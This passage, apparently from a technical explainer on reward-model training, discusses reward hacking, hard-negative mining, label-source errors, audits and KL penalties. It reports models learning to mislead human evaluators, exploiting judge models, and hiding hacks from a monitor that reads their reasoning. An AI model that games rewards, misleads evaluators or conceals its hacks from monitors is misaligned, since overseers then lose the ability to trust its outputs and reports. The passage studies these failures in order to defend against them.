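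where the variance is over the initial policy's responses, averaged over prompts. If the variance falls to an eighth, this lower bound on the time doubles. A reward model can therefore rank every pair correctly and still teach very slowly. To demonstrate this, Razin and colleagues compressed the gold model's scores without changing their order. In six epochs of training, the compressed model raised the gold reward much less than reward models that ranked a third of the policy's pairs wrongly.

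After one epoch, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on policy outputs. The negative correlation depends heavily on the artificial compressed model, and Razin and colleagues stress that accuracy is still desirable. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. Reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on policy outputs tended to cause reward hacking. In long runs, the gold reward could fall with any of the imperfect reward models.

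Mining can change the variance of the reward scores, which can distort a test of whether it reduces hacking. Suppose a policy writes four kinds of response equally often, with scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the first is an exploit. If mining lowers the exploit's score to 0, the variance falls from 1.5 to 0.19. A policy trained on the new scores for the same number of steps may move much less, and it will hack less partly for that reason. A fair comparison should therefore plot the gold reward against KL divergence as well as against training steps.

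### When average accuracy hides the errors that matter

A reward model can become more accurate on the current policy's outputs without improving on the responses that the policy is about to learn. Imagine a test set of 1,000 labelled pairs, in which 100 pairs contain a response that scores above 3. These are the reward model's results before and after a round of mining:

| Pairs | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
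|---|---|---|---|
| No response above 3 | 900 | 630 (70%) | 720 (80%) |
| A response above 3 | 100 | 60 (60%) | 60 (60%) |
| All | 1,000 | 690 (69%) | 780 (78%) |

Overall accuracy has risen by 9 points. But policy training raises scores, so suppose that 80% of the pairs soon contain a response scoring above 3. If each model's accuracy on pairs with and without such a response stayed the same, the new reward model would be right on 64% of the pairs and the old one on 62%, so the gain would shrink from 9 points to 2.

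The test set is also too small to measure accuracy at high scores. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, and cutting it to 2 points takes about 600 pairs. It makes sense to oversample high-scoring responses for testing, as a mining loop does for training, and to report accuracy on them separately. These should be responses that the new reward model scores highly. Reusing the responses that the old model overrated would give the new one an unfair advantage, because it has just trained on similar cases.

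For each prompt, Frick and colleagues sampled up to 32 responses whose correctness a program could check. They selected the response the reward model scored highest among the first $K$, and plotted how often it was correct as $K$ grew. With a good reward model, this accuracy keeps rising. On a set of programming problems, many of the reward models selected worse answers as $K$ increased, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a response that exploits the reward model.

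Best-of-32 sampling takes little enough compute to run after every round, but its KL divergence from the policy is only about 2.5 nats, so it can't reveal errors that appear much later in training.

### Mistakes that the label source shares

Even a perfect score on all these tests may not mean much if the labels are wrong. A reward model's error has two parts:

$$r_\theta - r_{\text{gold}} = (r_\theta - r_{\text{label}}) + (r_{\text{label}} - r_{\text{gold}})$$

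Here $r_{\text{label}}$ is the score implied by the label source's judgements. Mining finds and reduces the first part but cannot detect the second, because the label source approves the responses in question. This limitation is the main objection to mining as a remedy for reward hacking.

An invented example shows the consequence. A policy can give three kinds of answer to a hard question:

| Answer | Gold reward | Label source | Reward model before mining | After mining |
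|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Wrong and padded | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Wrong but persuasive | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Mining changes the highest-scoring answer from the padded one to the persuasive wrong one. Labellers would report that the policy had improved from 0 to 2.5, but its gold reward would still be zero.

The outcome isn't inevitable, because what a policy learns depends on which answers it samples as well as how they score. If correct answers are common in its samples and persuasive wrong ones are rare, the policy may settle on correct answers for a long time. That is likely on easy questions. On questions the policy can't answer, all its samples are wrong, and training will favour the ones that the label source accepts.

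### Summaries that mostly copied

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* gives an early example from a working loop. By the end of OpenAI's online training, the summarising policies were copying whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles.

The labellers preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But a much simpler program, which copied the first three sentences of the text, beat the trained policy 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news.

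The policy copied a little more selectively than that program. It opened with the first three words of the source in 78% of news summaries, but in only 1.4% of those where the article began with a label or other preamble. But the language model already skipped preambles before this training, so the reward model may have taught it only to copy.

The OpenAI team offers two explanations: copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but not copying. The team checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset. For the copying policy, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. By this measure, the labellers were rewarding more accurate summaries.

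Accuracy can't explain why the labellers preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries, though. The team suspects that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. If so, the reward model had learned the criterion the labellers actually used, and further rounds with the same labellers would only have taught it that criterion more precisely.

The team labelled ordinary samples, so this was not hard-negative mining. Selecting the highest-scoring summaries would probably not have helped, because labellers would have approved the copied ones.

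### Persuasive wrong answers

Copied summaries were at least mostly true, but the persuasive answer in the table above is wrong. Wen and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that models became better at convincing human evaluators of wrong answers after RLHF. An evaluator who accepts a wrong answer can't label it as a hard negative, so the mining loop would add it to the data as a good response.

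Judge models have similar weaknesses, such as approving a response that consists of a single punctuation mark. The policies in *Reward Under Attack* earned high scores from process reward models while solving almost none of their problems. A mining loop that took its labels from those reward models would inherit their errors.

A person would notice a lone punctuation mark at once, but an expert might need an hour to recognize that a proof is wrong. The objection is therefore strongest for responses that are hard to judge, which mining tends to select.

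### Better-informed labellers

One option is to give the label source more information. The best evidence for this comes from *ContextRL*, where judges caught far more faulty reasoning when given a full worked solution instead of the final answer, and the resulting policy was better. But somebody has to supply the worked solutions, so this helps least with questions that nobody can yet answer.

A new instruction to penalise copying might have been enough to stop the copying in the summaries, but nobody noticed the problem in time, partly because labelling during training made quality control harder.

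However, the hired labellers' low agreement with the team was a warning sign. When choosing the best of four responses, team members agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the labellers only 46% of the time on Reddit summaries and 38% on cheerful story endings. Random choices would agree 25% of the time. If labellers disagree with experts much more than experts disagree among themselves, the two groups are probably using different criteria. A team can measure both rates of agreement with a few hundred comparisons before it starts a loop.

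### Several independent sources

Another reply is to combine label sources that make different mistakes. The gain depends on how much their mistakes differ. In Frick and colleagues' tests on human preference pairs, the best single judge model was right 67.7% of the time, and a group of judges was right 68.6% of the time. No judge could reach 100% because people's preferences vary, but the group's small advantage suggests that the judges made many of the same mistakes.

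Requiring two models to agree also reduces the amount of data. For RewardBench 2's factuality questions, GPT-4o labelled the responses and Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked the results. Malik and colleagues discarded the questions on which the two disagreed, about 30% of the total. In a mining loop, the same filter would discard many of the contested responses that the reward model most needs to learn from.

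An independent source can be useful even if it is too crude to supply labels. In the summarisation experiment, the team also calculated ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. On news articles, the copying policy averaged 28.7 and the model trained on human summaries averaged 31.1, although labellers preferred the copying policy 80% to 20%. Such a large disagreement is a good reason to read the outputs. But ROUGE wouldn't have identified copying as the fault, because the program that copied the first three sentences scored 31.6.

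### Held-out audits

A third reply is to have people who did not label the training data judge a sample of the policy's outputs, and to keep their judgements out of training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warns against using the same labellers to train and evaluate a policy, because a good result would show only that the policy has learned what those labellers reward.

An audit can be fairly small. If an exploit appears in 1% of responses, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. Auditors should also read the highest-scoring responses, since rare exploits are concentrated there.

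An audit's result depends heavily on what the auditors look for. The OpenAI team's accuracy check made the copying policy look excellent, but a count of copied sentences showed that it was copying. EvoRS had a related problem, because the guidance given to the model that revised the criteria closely matched the audit's categories. An open-ended reading by someone who doesn't know the training criteria is a useful addition to any checklist.

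Repeated use also makes an audit less reliable. If a team keeps whichever reward model does best in the audit, it also favors models that benefit from the auditors' mistakes. This selection pressure is much weaker than in policy training, because the team chooses among perhaps a dozen models instead of millions of samples, but it should still reserve some auditors or test questions for a final check.

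### Penalising only what a detector can see

A policy can avoid a penalty by stopping the bad behaviour or by hiding it from the detector. In one example, Google analysed an existing small training run to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

During training, the model's use of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of its hacks that the model failed to mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

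We can combine these figures if we assume the number of hacks grew by the same 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 were openly discussed. By the end there would be 126, of which 46 were silent and 80 were openly discussed. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by a tenth. A developer who judged the model by its wording would have thought it was hacking less.

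In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that pressure on the reasoning caused the change. The first run was small and separate from any production model, which limits what we can infer from it about larger systems.

A mining loop could produce the same effect, though this experiment did not involve mining. Suppose the label source reads a policy's reasoning and rejects a solution that openly hard-codes the expected answers, but accepts another that hard-codes them without saying so. If the loop pairs the two, almost everything they share cancels out of the gradient, so the reward model learns to penalise the admission but not the hard-coding.

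The label source should therefore judge what the solution does, for instance by running it on hidden tests, and the reward model should not see the reasoning. The developer can then use the reasoning as an independent check, but only as long as training doesn't optimize the reasoning.

### Mining alongside other defences

KL penalties, ensembles and early stopping limit the damage from a faulty reward model without correcting it. They work differently from mining, so a developer can use them alongside it.

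Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose the reference policy produces good and mediocre answers equally often, and an exploit a thousandth as often as either. The reward model scores the good answer 1, the mediocre one 0 and the exploit 3.

| Setting | Exploits per good answer | Good answers per mediocre answer |
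|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.05 | 7 |
| Weak penalty, $\beta = 0.2$ | 22 | 148 |
| Weak penalty after mining lowers the exploit's score to 0 | 0.000007 | 148 |

The strong penalty keeps the exploit rare but also holds back good answers, while the weak one lets the exploit take over. If mining has lowered the exploit's score, the developer can use the weak penalty and get most of the benefit. Removing the penalty altogether would be unwise, because there may be other exploits that nobody has found yet. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, which is consistent with using mining to correct known exploits and the penalty to guard against unknown ones.

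Early stopping is a serious alternative to mining. Adv-RM raised the best gold score only slightly and mainly kept the score from falling later. If a developer could have stopped an ordinary run at its peak, mining would have added little in that experiment. The nine ordinary reward models in Malik and colleagues' PPO tests also produced policies of nearly equal quality at their best checkpoints.

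To stop at the peak, though, the developer needs independent judgements throughout the run to tell when the gold reward starts to fall. These cost about as much as labels for mining. Early stopping also gives up whatever the policy could have learned later.

A few studies test mining and ensembles together. Beigi and colleagues found that retraining the reward model on the search policy's responses reduced sycophancy more than averaging several reward models did, but a detector that acted during policy training reduced it more than either. Wolf and colleagues found that, with their larger reward models, combining the models from all rounds worked almost as well as training one model on all the data.

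Changes to the reference policy can confound these comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues greatly improved one small policy by periodically resetting the reference, without retraining the reward model. Many loops reset the reference or restart the policy whenever they retrain the reward model. Any study of mining therefore needs a control run with the same resets and the old reward model. It should also use the same number of labels for each defence.
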